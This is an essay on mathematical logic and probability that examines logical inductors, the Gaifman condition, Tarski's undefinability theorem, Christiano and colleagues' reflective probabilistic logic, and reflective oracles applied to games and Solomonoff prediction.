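Garrabrant and colleagues interpret self-trust as confidence that later beliefs will be accurate, which makes sense for a digit of π because more computation eventually reveals the answer. The theorem also holds for undecidable sentences, where this interpretation can mislead. For example, a market over PA whose anchor holds the price of Con(PA) at 10 cents satisfies the theorem, although Con(PA) is true and its price will never get close to $1. For such a sentence, self-trust only means that today's prices agree with the market's expectation of its later prices.

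### The cost of avoiding paradox

Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that requiring trades to vary continuously with prices lets logical inductors avoid the standard paradoxes of self-reference.

However, continuity would not be enough for a logically omniscient reasoner, which has to price χₙ at $1 if it is true and at zero if it is false, on day n itself. A price of $1 makes χₙ false and a price of zero makes it true, so no price is correct, which is the liar paradox again. A logical inductor avoids the paradox because it may be uncertain about a decidable sentence until the deductive process settles it. Provability induction doesn't remove this freedom, since the list of χₙ contains both true and false sentences.

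The market's price for χₙ on day n is also never right. With p = 0.8, the price approaches 80 cents as n grows, so it remains off by about 20 cents if χₙ is true and about 80 cents if it is false. The paper calls this result "paradox resistance", meaning that no efficient trader can profit from these errors forever.

One could instead try to make trading exact. *Market Logic I* allows strategies with a whole range of possible orders at a single price. A trader can then buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every price above it, which a continuous strategy can only approximate. But the trader's behavior is indeterminate at exactly 80 cents, the price where χₙ is difficult, so the vagueness doesn't go away.

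The guarantees also cover only sequences of sentences. Garrabrant's *What Would I Do?* describes a logical inductor's probabilities as good for sentences that have n as a parameter, when n is large. No single error violates the criterion, so a logical inductor could even price χ₁₀₀₀ at zero on day 1,000, which would make χ₁₀₀₀ true. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the brain scanner story, which describes a single morning rather than an infinite series of them.

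This matters for Garrabrant's use of the theory to build algorithms that consult predictions of their own output. The output of a deterministic algorithm is a mathematical fact, so a logical inductor can price claims about it. An algorithm that outputs 1 exactly when "this algorithm outputs 1" is priced below 80 cents would be another form of χₙ. The theorem describes the prices of such claims over a long series of algorithms, but it doesn't predict what any one algorithm will do.

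Finally, PA's language can express χₙ but not the classical liar sentence, because arithmetic can define the price on day n but not truth. The dated sentences therefore pose a problem of prediction that Tarski's theorem doesn't address. A version about the limiting price would be more like the liar sentence, because no single day's calculation can determine whether that price is below 80 cents. A trader betting on it might wait forever for the bet to settle.

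## Why no definable probability matches arithmetical truth

A logical inductor can price every instance of a generalization at nearly $1 and the generalization itself at 60 cents. This gap could be a fault of markets, or it could be unavoidable in any reasonable assignment of probabilities to arithmetical sentences. To find out which, we can ask what properties such an assignment can have, whether or not it comes from a market.

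Philosophers asked this long before logical induction. Inductive logic tries to describe learning from evidence by giving probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. In a series of papers that began in 1956, Hilary Putnam made two demands on it (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, 2026). The language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, so it needs at least arithmetic. The probabilities should be accessible, because Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design for a machine that learns.

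Mercier and colleagues measure accessibility by how hard a probability is to define. The most accessible probabilities are computable, which means a program can take a sentence and a number n and return the sentence's probability to within 2⁻ⁿ. Limit-computable probabilities are next. For these, a program's guesses converge to the sentence's probability, but nobody can say how fast. More generally, a probability is definable if some formula of arithmetic, however complicated, picks out its approximations. Putnam's second demand rules out at least the undefinable probabilities.

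### How instances force certainty

The two demands collide over a rule that Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. A probability P meets the Gaifman condition if, for every property F that the language can express,

P(some x has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)).

The rule for "every x has F" is the same, with "and" in place of "or". The rule looks like common sense about numbers, because if some number has F, then 0 has it, or 1 has it, or 2 has it, and so on, so no probability should be left over for any other number.

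Over PA, a coherent probability that meets this condition can't be uncertain about any arithmetical sentence. The proof sorts sentences by how many alternating layers of "some" and "every" they begin with. A Σ₁ sentence has the form "some x has F" and a Π₁ sentence has the form "every x has F", where a computer can test whether a given x has F. A Σ₂ sentence has the form "for some x, every y …" and a Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x, some y …". PA proves every sentence equivalent to one of these forms, perhaps with more layers.

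1. If a computer can check a sentence outright, PA proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false. Coherence then gives it probability 1 or 0 correctly.
2. Take a Σ₁ sentence, "some x has F". If it is true, some number k has F, so F(k) has probability 1, and so does the sentence, which follows from F(k). If it is false, then F(0), F(1), F(2) and the rest all have probability 0. Joining finitely many of them with "or" still gives 0, so by the Gaifman condition the whole sentence has probability 0.
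3. A Π₁ sentence is the negation of a Σ₁ sentence, so its probability is 1 minus a number that is already correct. Con(PA) is a Π₁ sentence, so it gets probability 1.
4. The instances of a Σ₂ sentence are Π₁ sentences, whose probabilities are correct by step 3. Repeating the argument of step 2 settles the Σ₂ sentences, and repeating step 3 settles the Π₂ sentences. The same two moves deal with three layers, then four, and so on.

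The argument uses the Gaifman condition only in the second half of step 2 and in its repetitions at higher levels. Without the condition, a false Σ₁ sentence that PA can't refute, such as "PA is inconsistent", can have a probability of 40%.

Mercier and colleagues' version needs two corrections. Their theorem requires the probability of "A or B", when A and B exclude each other, to be the product of the two probabilities, but it should be the sum. With a product, the probabilities of A and "not A" would have to multiply to 1, so every sentence, true or false, would get probability 1. Their proof uses the sum. The proof also derives the Σ₁ case from PA's ability to prove every true Σ₁ sentence, which doesn't cover the false ones.

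So over PA, a probability that meets the condition must assign 1 to every true arithmetical sentence and 0 to every false one. If an arithmetical formula defined the probability's approximations, then the true sentences would be exactly those whose approximation to within 1/4 is above 1/2, and truth would be definable in arithmetic. Tarski's theorem rules this out, so no such probability is definable, let alone computable.

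Every definable coherent probability gives some true sentence of arithmetic a probability of one half or less. If one put every true sentence above one half, it would put every false sentence below one half, and the formula "its probability is above one half" would define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. This result also applies to the limiting prices of every logical inductor.

### Admitting only the ordinary numbers

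Gaifman and the computer scientist Marc Snir developed the best-known framework of this kind in 1982. Its arithmetical sentences are always about the ordinary numbers, not non-standard models. The uncertainty is about extra predicates that stand for observations, such as "swan number 50 is white". Every arithmetical truth has probability 1 from the start, so Tarski's theorem applies directly.

Mercier and colleagues claim that this restriction on the models implies the Gaifman condition for every sentence in the language, including those about swans. They reason that if every swan has an ordinary number, then "some swan is black" is true in exactly the models where swan 0 is black, or swan 1 is, and so on. Its probability should then be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n swans is black.

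That last step needs more than coherence, which only covers adding finitely many probabilities at a time. Suppose exactly one swan in an endless row is black, and every position is equally likely. Each position must have probability 0, since equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. Every finite stretch of the row then has probability 0 of containing the black swan, although "some swan is black" has probability 1. The probability is coherent and all the models contain only ordinary numbers, but the Gaifman condition fails. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) notes that on models of this kind, the Gaifman condition guarantees the stronger, infinite form of addition. This gap doesn't matter in pure arithmetic, where the restriction to ordinary numbers already makes probability match truth.

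Gaifman and Snir knew that their probabilities were undefinable, so they counted a probability as definable if its values on the simplest observational sentences are definable, since those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reasonably object that these simple sentences contain no arithmetic beyond names for numbers. Gaifman and Snir's remedy gives up Putnam's first demand to meet his second.

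One compromise is to cover only part of arithmetic. For any fixed number of layers, say five, arithmetic can define truth, and therefore probabilities, for sentences with at most that many layers. But a computable probability of this sort would cover only sentences whose "some" and "every" range over numbers up to a stated bound. Mercier and colleagues reject this restriction as too severe.

### What remains without the condition

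They prefer to drop the condition and ask only for coherence relative to what PA proves, which some definable probabilities satisfy. The logician Solomon Feferman observed in 1960 that PA can define completions of itself. Going through all sentences and accepting each one that causes no contradiction produces a limit-computable completion. Assigning 1 to every sentence in that completion and 0 to every other gives a coherent, limit-computable probability.

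This probability can't serve as a starting point for learning, because it is certain about everything and no evidence can change it. Mercier and colleagues therefore start the process from several different finite sets of observational claims and take a weighted average of the results. The same method works for independent sentences. If one completion starts from PA + Con(PA) with weight 0.6 and another from PA + ¬Con(PA) with weight 0.4, then Con(PA) has probability 0.6. Conditional probabilities are ratios of these numbers, so they are also limit-computable.

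A mixture of finitely many completions still gives probability 0 to some sentences that PA can't refute, because they are false in every completion used. Demski's method, which builds completions at random, avoids this, and according to the post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a program can approximate the resulting probabilities.

Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can compute a coherent probability to arbitrary precision. Suppose one could, and let A₁, A₂, A₃, ... be a list of all sentences. The probabilities of A₁ and "not A₁" add up to 1, so at least one is above zero, and increasingly close approximations will eventually identify one that is. The program keeps that sentence. Suppose it is A₁, with probability 0.3. Then the probabilities of "A₁ and A₂" and "A₁ and not A₂" add up to 0.3, so at least one of these is also above zero, and the program can find it in the same way.

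Going through the whole list like this decides every sentence. The sentences kept so far always have a positive joint probability, so PA never refutes them together. The result is a completion of PA that a program can list, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

The same argument also rules out a program that only supplies rising lower bounds for each probability. A lower bound for "not A" gives an upper bound for A, and together the two bounds let one compute the probability of A to any precision.

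### Certainty about the simplest generalizations

Perhaps the Gaifman condition is too strong because it covers every layer. A weaker version would cover only Π₁ sentences, such as Con(PA) or Goldbach's conjecture, and require a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true Π₁ sentence to become certain of it in the limit. Some definable coherent probabilities satisfy this version. One can be built by starting the completion process from PA together with all the true Π₁ sentences, a set that is definable in arithmetic.

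No program can approximate them. Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up a result about this in July 2013, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which released it in 2014. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they proved that any probability assignment that converges to certainty about true Π₁ sentences and satisfies some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π₂ sentences.

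A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Let a program produce an estimate for every sentence each day, and assume three things:

- the estimates for every true Π₁ sentence tend to 1;
- if PA proves that A implies B, and the estimates for A tend to 1, so do those for B;
- the estimates for a sentence and its negation add up to 1 in the limit.

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to

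"for every k and m, the estimate for S is below 1/k on some day after day m".

Suppose S were false. Then, for some k and m, the estimate for S would be at least 1/k on every day after day m. A computer could check that claim day by day, so it is a true Π₁ sentence, and its estimates tend to 1. It implies "not S", so the estimates for "not S" also tend to 1 and those for S tend to 0. This contradicts the claim that the estimates for S stay at or above 1/k after day m. So S is true, and its estimates come arbitrarily close to zero on infinitely many days. A reasoner who becomes certain of every true Π₁ sentence will therefore repeatedly be almost certain that this true Π₂ sentence is false.

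In their 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's result to explain why their algorithm can't have one of seventeen properties that people have wanted from reasoning about mathematics. The algorithm has the first twelve properties on their list but can't have the thirteenth, certainty about true generalizations. They point out that no computable process can have this property if its limit is fully coherent, whether or not the limit is open-minded about sentences that nobody has proved or refuted.

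This result answers part of the complaint about a price of 10 cents for Con(PA). No computable process with a coherent limit can assign limiting probability 1 to every true Π₁ sentence, so every such process must remain unsure of some true generalization. But the result doesn't justify being unsure of Con(PA) in particular, because an anchor can hold its price at 99 cents, and can do the same for any finite list of true Π₁ sentences.

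### Keeping the condition and giving up computation

Hutter and colleagues make the opposite choice. They want a probability that can learn general laws from instances, and they prove exactly what that takes. The probability of "every x has F", given its first n instances, is

P(every x has F) / P(F holds in the first n instances).

This ratio tends to 1 if and only if the numerator is positive and the denominator converges to it. The Gaifman condition ensures this convergence. Requiring the law's initial probability to be positive is a form of non-dogmatism.

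They then construct a probability that meets both. A model is "separating" if, roughly, whenever something in it has a property, something with a name in the language does too. For arithmetic, this excludes the unnamed extra elements of non-standard models. They list all the sentences that are true in at least one separating model, and choose such a model for each. The first chosen model gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and the ith 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. Every sentence on the list gets a positive probability, because the model chosen for it has positive weight.

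The construction is easy to describe, but no program can carry it out, because no program can make the list or determine which sentences are true in the chosen models. Hutter and colleagues also describe a procedure that takes one sentence at a time and splits the probability between the sentence and its negation. They say it is not an algorithm, since there is no general way to decide which combinations have a model.

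Their probability covers sentences about anything and doesn't presuppose the axioms of arithmetic. Their logic is strong enough to state those axioms in a single sentence, so one can condition on them. The conditioned probability still meets the Gaifman condition, so the layer-by-layer argument applies and every arithmetical truth gets probability 1. A reasoner with these beliefs could still learn from experience that all swans are white.

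The conditioned probability would also be dogmatic by the standard of logical induction. The sentence "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA but true only in non-standard models, so the conditioned probability gives it 0. Hutter and colleagues require positive probability only for sentences with a separating model, and they show that requiring it for every sentence with a model can conflict with the Gaifman condition. A logical inductor gives positive probability to every sentence that PA doesn't refute, and this alone makes it violate the Gaifman condition, regardless of computability.

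### Where logical induction falls

| Probability | Coherent over PA | Gaifman condition | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and colleagues', given the axioms of arithmetic | yes | yes | undefinable |
| A completion of PA plus all true Π₁ sentences | yes | only for the simplest generalizations | definable, not limit-computable |
| Mercier and colleagues' mixture of completions | yes | no | limit-computable |
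| Limiting prices of a logical inductor | yes | no | limit-computable |
| A logical inductor's prices on day n | no | not in general | computable |

As the last row shows, no computable probability is coherent over PA. A program computes each day's prices, so a logical inductor's prices must be incoherent on every day, however long it runs, and can be coherent only in the limit. A better algorithm would have the same defect.

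The limiting prices break the Gaifman condition because they are $1 for each bounded claim that PA has no contradiction but less than $1 for Con(PA). A coherent probability that satisfied the condition would match arithmetical truth, which no program can approach in the limit. Any coherent probability that a program can approach must therefore break the condition somewhere, whether or not it comes from a market.

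### Whether a limit is any use

Mercier and colleagues are not happy with the limit-computable probabilities they construct, because at any stage of the calculation no one knows how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that for finite beings such a probability is "as useless as a function that cannot be arithmetically defined". Statisticians often rely on long-run results, but with some guarantee, missing here, of how fast the errors shrink as the data grow.

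A defender of logical induction can answer that the reasoner on day n is meant to use that day's prices, which a program has computed exactly, rather than the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues make a related point in their 2017 paper. We could be right about theorems in the limit by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing it to 1 when we find a proof, but this wouldn't help anyone who needs an opinion before then.

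Closeness to the limit is the wrong test of a logical inductor's prices. If the inductor can't yet compute a distant digit of π, 10 cents is a good price for the claim that the digit is 7, even though the limit of that price is $0 or $1.

This is a good answer to the objection as Mercier and colleagues state it, but the objection can be restated. The results about day n hold once n is large enough, with no bound on how large that is. They describe how the pricing of a whole pattern of sentences converges, instead of the price of one sentence, but they still don't guarantee how fast. A scientist who distrusts a statistical method with no known rate of convergence should distrust provability induction for the same reason.

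At the end of their paper, Mercier and colleagues call for a computable probability that "learns *logically*", somewhere between knowing every theorem and ignoring logic altogether. They suggest allowing "impossible worlds", which needn't be consistent, and a modest rule that given A and "A implies B", the probability of B should be 1. They don't discuss logical induction, which already has something like impossible worlds. Its plausible worlds can contradict PA until the deductive process rules them out.

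The modest rule is surprisingly easy to satisfy. One computable procedure assigns an independent fair coin to every sentence that the logical connectives can't break down further, works out the compound sentences with truth tables, and each day conditions on the theorems released so far. This procedure obeys the rule whenever the conditions have positive probability. But because the coins are independent, seeing ninety-nine theorems that follow an obvious pattern may not change the probability it gives the hundredth.

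A logical inductor makes the opposite tradeoff. On a particular day, it may fail to infer B from A and "A implies B". But over a long enough series of cases that a program can list efficiently, the price of B given those two conditions approaches $1, provided the price of the conditions doesn't shrink to zero. The market also learns patterns. As an answer to the call for logical learning, this is closer to what a mathematician does, though it is a sequence of computable functions rather than the single function Mercier and colleagues had in mind.

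The defense is weaker for independent sentences. PA never proves Con(PA), so an early price can't be a prediction of a later proof. The general theorems guarantee only that the price will settle somewhere between $0 and $1, with no bound on when. An anchor gives a stronger guarantee for a sentence already known to be independent. With an anchor at 90 cents, the limit is known in advance, though only because whoever built the market chose it, and the price can be 10 cents or more away from it on at most 300 days. This is consistent with the result that no coherent probability is computable, because that result only rules out a single program that works for every sentence, and the values for some sentences can still be known.

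## Does pricing solve the definability problem or move it?

Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, but it doesn't rule out a formula that defines what a reasoner believes. Garrabrant and colleagues count it among their main results that a logical inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs and avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This may be a way around Tarski's theorem, or it may only move the paradox elsewhere.

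### What dated prices achieve

The case that pricing solves the problem runs as follows:

1. A reasoner's beliefs at a given time are the prices on that day.
2. A program computes those prices, so PA proves or refutes every statement about the price of a given sentence on a given day.
3. A logical inductor learns such statements. On late enough days it prices them accurately, except where a price is too close to the threshold in question.
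4. So the reasoner can describe its own beliefs in the language of arithmetic without paradox.

The premises are true, at least for long series of sentences, and the conclusion follows. Even a series of dated liar sentences only pushes each day's price towards a threshold.

But the conclusion is about belief, so it doesn't answer the question Tarski's theorem raises about defining truth. Arithmetic could always describe the output of a program, even one that gives every sentence a probability of 1/2. Logical induction's real achievement is to add the third premise, that the reasoner's beliefs about its own prices become accurate.

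To get around Tarski's theorem, beliefs would have to fill part of the role of truth. A single day's prices are poor candidates because they are incoherent and will change. Limiting prices seem better because they are coherent and fixed, but the problem is that they can be defined in arithmetic.

### A liar sentence about the limit

The limiting price of a sentence is above 1/2 if, for some numbers k and m, its price is at least 1/2 + 1/k on every day after day m. PA's language can express this condition, so the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence λ for which PA proves

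λ ↔ "the limiting price of λ is not above 1/2".

If the price of λ settles above 50 cents, λ is false. If it settles at 50 cents or below, λ is true.

| Limiting price of λ | λ is | Where the market ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | false | on the wrong side of 50 cents |
| 10 cents | true | on the wrong side of 50 cents |
| 50 cents | true | on neither side |

No market can end up on the right side of 1/2, and the argument doesn't depend on markets or even on coherence. If a formula of arithmetic defines a probability, that formula can replace "the limiting price" in the argument, and the lemma then gives a sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is not above 1/2. Every definable probability is therefore either at most 1/2 on some true sentence or above 1/2 on some false one. Hutter and colleagues' probability can match arithmetical truth only because no formula of arithmetic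 defines it.

Assuming that PA proves only true sentences, it neither proves nor refutes λ. If PA proved λ, the limiting price of λ would be $1, which would make λ false. If PA refuted λ, the limiting price would be $0, which would make λ true.

Because λ is independent, no trader can profit from the market's error. If the price of λ settles at 10 cents, then λ is true, but a trader who keeps buying it still loses without limit in the plausible worlds where λ is false.

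The deductive process settles each dated liar sentence, so traders can force the prices of these sentences towards their threshold, but nothing forces the price of λ towards 50 cents. An anchor, the extra trader that holds an independent sentence at a chosen price, can hold λ at any price between $0 and $1.

An anchor is safe only if its sentence is independent, but the proof that λ is independent assumes that the market is a logical inductor. To avoid this circularity, the anchor is designed to stop trading if the deductive process ever settles its sentence. The anchor then loses only a limited amount whether or not the sentence is independent, so the market is a logical inductor. For any sentence, one can write a program for the market with such an anchor on that sentence, so the diagonal lemma gives a λ about the market with an anchor on λ itself. Since that market is a logical inductor,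 λ is independent, so the anchor never stops trading and the price converges to the chosen fraction.

Whoever builds the market can thus choose which error it makes. If the anchor is at 90 cents, the builder knows that λ is false, but the market's prices can never come to reflect that certainty. A second market with an anchor that holds λ at 1 cent could price λ better, but it has a liar sentence of its own.

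### What a market expects of its own limit

A market that prices λ at 90 cents gives a 90% probability to the claim that λ's price will end up at 50 cents or less. Yet it predicts λ's price on specific days accurately. For any computable function f, the claim "λ costs more than 85 cents on day f(n)" is true for all sufficiently large n, and PA can prove each of these instances by running the market's program. By provability induction, the price of this claim on day n tends to $1. So on a late day n, the market gives a probability close to 1 that λ will still cost more than 85 cents on day 2ⁿ, or on day Ack(n, n), and a 90% probability that the price will eventually fall to 50 cents or below.

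These beliefs fit together in the same way as the market's beliefs about PA's consistency. In the non-standard models where λ is true, the price falls on a day whose number is larger than every ordinary number. The market's beliefs are therefore right about the price on each ordinary day but wrong about its behavior in the long run.

The same gap can occur for a sentence that isn't paradoxical. We can modify a logical inductor over PA so that it also searches for a contradiction in PA and sets every price to $0 from the day it finds one. It never finds one, so the change doesn't affect its prices. PA can prove that the limiting price of "1 + 1 = 2" is $0 if PA is inconsistent and, by formalizing the proof that the prices of theorems go to $1, that it is $1 if PA is consistent. PA therefore proves that "The limiting price of 1 + 1 = 2 is above 50 cents" is equivalent to Con(PA). If the price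 of Con(PA) settles at 60 cents, so does the price of this claim, although the price of "1 + 1 = 2" goes to $1.

So the third premise of the argument that pricing solves the problem fails once we replace "on day n" with "in the limit". A logical inductor's knowledge of its own prices on particular days doesn't give it knowledge of its limiting prices.

### A probability symbol that is almost exact

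Three years before logical induction, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried a more direct approach in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which announced the result, called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. An excerpt there describes two standard responses to the theorem: discussing truth only in a richer language, or accepting that some sentences, such as the liar, are neither true nor false. With the second response, according to the excerpt, the language can't express that a sentence is undefined, and many useful self-referential sentences become undefined along with the paradoxical ones.

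Their alternative adds a new symbol, Pr, to a language that contains arithmetic. Let P be a coherent function that gives each sentence φ a probability P(φ). Pr is meant to stand for P inside the language, so P also gives probabilities to sentences about Pr. We would like P to be right about itself, and the obvious rule is that if a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b".

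No coherent P obeys this rule. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "Pr(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were 1, P would assign probability 1 to "Pr(G) is 1", which contradicts G, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were less than 1, P would assign probability 1 to "Pr(G) is less than 1", which is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1.

Christiano and colleagues therefore leave out the endpoints. Their reflection rule is that, for all fractions a and b,

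if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

If P obeys this rule, its beliefs about its own probabilities are correct to any number of decimal places, but its beliefs about their exact values may be wrong or uncertain. For example, if P(φ) is 0.7, then P assigns probability 1 to Pr(φ) lying between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it may assign less than 1 to Pr(φ) being exactly 0.7.

The proof that such a P exists resembles MarketMaker's search for prices. It takes any coherent P, lists every claim of the form "a < Pr(φ) < b" that is true of P, and collects all the coherent probability assignments that give every listed claim probability 1. At least one exists, because we can take any model of the original theory and interpret Pr there as P. Any mixture of two such assignments is another. Each P therefore has a set of assignments, and we need a P that belongs to its own set. Kakutani's fixed-point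 theorem, a relative of Brouwer's for rules that send a point to a set of points, guarantees one if the sets satisfy a limit condition. If a sequence of P's converges, and a sequence of members of their respective sets converges too, the second limit must belong to the set of the first.

This depends on excluding the endpoints. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then in any sequence of probabilities converging to P, the values for φ eventually lie strictly between a and b too. From that point on, their sets contain only probabilities that are certain of "a < Pr(φ) < b", and any limit of those probabilities is also certain of it. If the endpoints were included, the values could approach b from above, and the limit would satisfy a condition that no member of the sequence did. Open intervals therefore have the same role here as continuous trading has in a logical inductor.

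A liar sentence shows how it works. Let M be equivalent to "Pr(M) is less than 1/2".

| Starting value of P(M) | Values of M in the resulting set |
|---|---|
| below 1/2 | only 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above 1/2 | only 0 |

In the middle row, the list contains only claims such as "Pr(M) is between 0.499 and 0.501", which leave open whether Pr(M) is slightly below 1/2. The only starting value that reappears in its own row is 1/2, so P(M) = 1/2, and P gives even odds to the claim that Pr(M) is below 1/2. A logical inductor treats its liar sentences in almost the same way, except that those sentences are dated.

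### What the loophole leaves out

The reflection rule makes P accurate about its own probabilities but doesn't guarantee that P is accurate about arithmetic. The existence proof still works if we consider only probability assignments that give Con(PA) 10%, so a P that obeys the rule can be as wrong about PA's consistency as a badly anchored market.

No program can compute P to arbitrary precision either, because no program can do so for any coherent probability over PA. Kakutani's theorem doesn't provide a way to find P. But a program can detect any violation of coherence or of the reflection rule from good enough approximations to finitely many values of P. A standard theorem about problems of this kind then implies that at least one suitable P is limit-computable, like the limiting prices.

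That brings back the earlier liar sentence. A limit-computable P can be defined in ordinary arithmetic, without the symbol Pr, so there is an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when P assigns it a probability of at most 1/2. P must assign this sentence either exactly 1/2 or a probability on the wrong side of 1/2. The reflection rule doesn't help, because it covers only statements about P made with Pr, and it doesn't make P assign probability 1 to the claim that Pr and the arithmetical definition agree.

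Two later results found limits even where the symbol Pr applies. The first concerns G, the sentence equivalent to "Pr(G) is less than 1". Under the reflection rule, P(G) must be 1, because if it were less, P would give G probability 1. So P gives probability 1 to the claim that Pr(G) is less than 1, although the actual value is 1. It also gives probability 1 to the claims that Pr(G) is more than 0.9, more than 0.99, and so on. In a probability distribution over complete theories, if every claim on an infinite list has probability 1, they are all true together with probability 1. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that P gives probability 1 to the claim that Pr(G) is less than 1 but greater than every ordinary fraction below 1.

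No ordinary number fits that description. The post concludes that P gives probability zero to the set of standard theories, which are true of the ordinary numbers and treat Pr as an ordinary function. P is therefore certain of something that can't be true of the ordinary numbers. The post says one can avoid this by requiring probabilities to add up only over finite lists. One can then place all the probability on standard theories and keep a version of the reflection rule, but this gives up addition over infinite lists, which most of probability theory uses.

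The second limit is that P can't give its own rule positive probability. *Definability of Truth* requires P to obey reflection, but this requirement is stated from outside P. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that P must give probability zero to the single sentence "Pr is coherent and obeys reflection for every sentence".

We can show this quickly using G. Suppose that sentence and G were both true. Then Pr(G) would be less than 1. By reflection, Pr would give probability 1 to "Pr(G) is less than 1", which is equivalent to G, so by coherence Pr(G) would be 1, a contradiction. The sentence therefore implies that G is false. But P gives G probability 1, so it must give the sentence probability 0.

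The post explains that this was disappointing because if P gave its own reliability any positive probability, one could condition on it, perhaps repeatedly, and get a more and more self-aware reasoner. One can't do this when the probability is zero. The comments suggest allowing small errors in the inner rule, but report that this also seems to fail when the rule covers all sentences at once and the permitted error is small. By comparison, a logical inductor over PA always gives some positive price to a true claim about itself, because PA never refutes a true sentence.

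### Oracles that answer at random

Reflective oracles grew out of Christiano's logic but deal with programs instead of sentences. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle, a device that answers questions no program could answer alone. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than a given fraction p. That program may consult the same oracle.

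For programs that are sure to halt with output 0 or 1, an oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules:

- if the probability is greater than p, it answers yes;
- if the probability is less than p, it answers no;
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The third rule deals with the liar. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would make itself wrong, so the oracle has to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows a random answer at the threshold. If the threshold is 80% instead, the oracle answers yes 20% of the time and the program outputs 1 with probability 80%.

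Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet these rules for all such programs at once. Every answer away from the threshold is correct, which is a stronger guarantee than a logical inductor can give on any particular day, but the answer at the threshold carries no information.

Fallenstein and colleagues developed reflective oracles to study games between players who know each other's programs. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be stable, because the loser would always do better by switching. With a reflective oracle, each player asks the oracle which choice has the higher expected payoff. When both players are equally likely to choose heads or tails, the expected payoffs are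 equal, so the oracle can answer randomly in a way that makes each player choose heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use the oracle this way always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone.

They also prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game comes from some reflective oracle. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and each wins a dollar if their choices match. It is an equilibrium for both to choose heads, for both to choose tails, or for both to toss a fair coin. Different reflective oracles produce each equilibrium, and the rules don't favor any of them.

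Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs 1 exactly when the oracle answers yes. The oracle can then always answer yes or always answer no, and either is consistent. With an endless list of such programs, an oracle's answers can spell out any infinite string of 0s and 1s, including strings that no computable process converges on. This fits with *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable but not all are. The paper also says it is hard to see what could justify the assumption that all the players share one oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses these oracles to define ideal learning agents that can predict both themselves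 and one another.

### A predictor inside its own class

The best recent case for reflective oracles concerns Solomonoff's predictor, a weighted mixture of programs that favors simpler ones. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes a mismatch in the original theory, where the mixture's forecasts are in general only limit-computable, one level of computability above the programs being mixed. Giving the programs an ordinary oracle doesn't help, because an oracle strong enough to compute the old forecasts also enlarges the class of programs, and the best predictor for the larger class is again one level above it.

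The obstacle is another form of the liar paradox. If a program could compute the forecasts exactly, it could always output the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, and the predictor would keep failing to predict a program in its own hypothesis class.

With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class. Let ν be any hypothesis in the class and K(ν) the length in bits of its shortest description. Kusum's predictor ξ satisfies

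ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

for every finite string of bits x, so no hypothesis in the class can ever outperform it by more than a fixed factor.

The program that tries to output the less likely bit is now in the class too, but it does the predictor little harm. Suppose its shortest description has 200 bits. Whenever the forecast is not exactly 1/2, the program outputs a bit to which the predictor gave less than even odds. The inequality limits such days to 200 on average. On all other days the forecast is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer at random, which makes the program's choice random too. The predictor succeeds by keeping the program from identifying a less likely bit, much as a logical inductor keeps its price so close to 80 cents that traders can't determine whether it is above or below.

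Because rules that use the forecasts stay in the class, the predictor can also learn partial patterns. In Kusum's example, every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the one before, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The reflective predictor learns this pattern, whereas Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the ordinary Solomonoff mixture can fail to learn it.

This still moves the undefinable part rather than removing it. If the oracle is limit-computable, its predictor's forecasts are definable in arithmetic, and so is a fixed approximation to each one that is within 10 percentage points. Always picking the bit with the lower approximate forecast produces a sequence on which the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 60%. A program with the oracle can't follow this rule, because its own approximations come from random answers and vary from run to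 run. The sequence is definable in arithmetic but lies outside the class.

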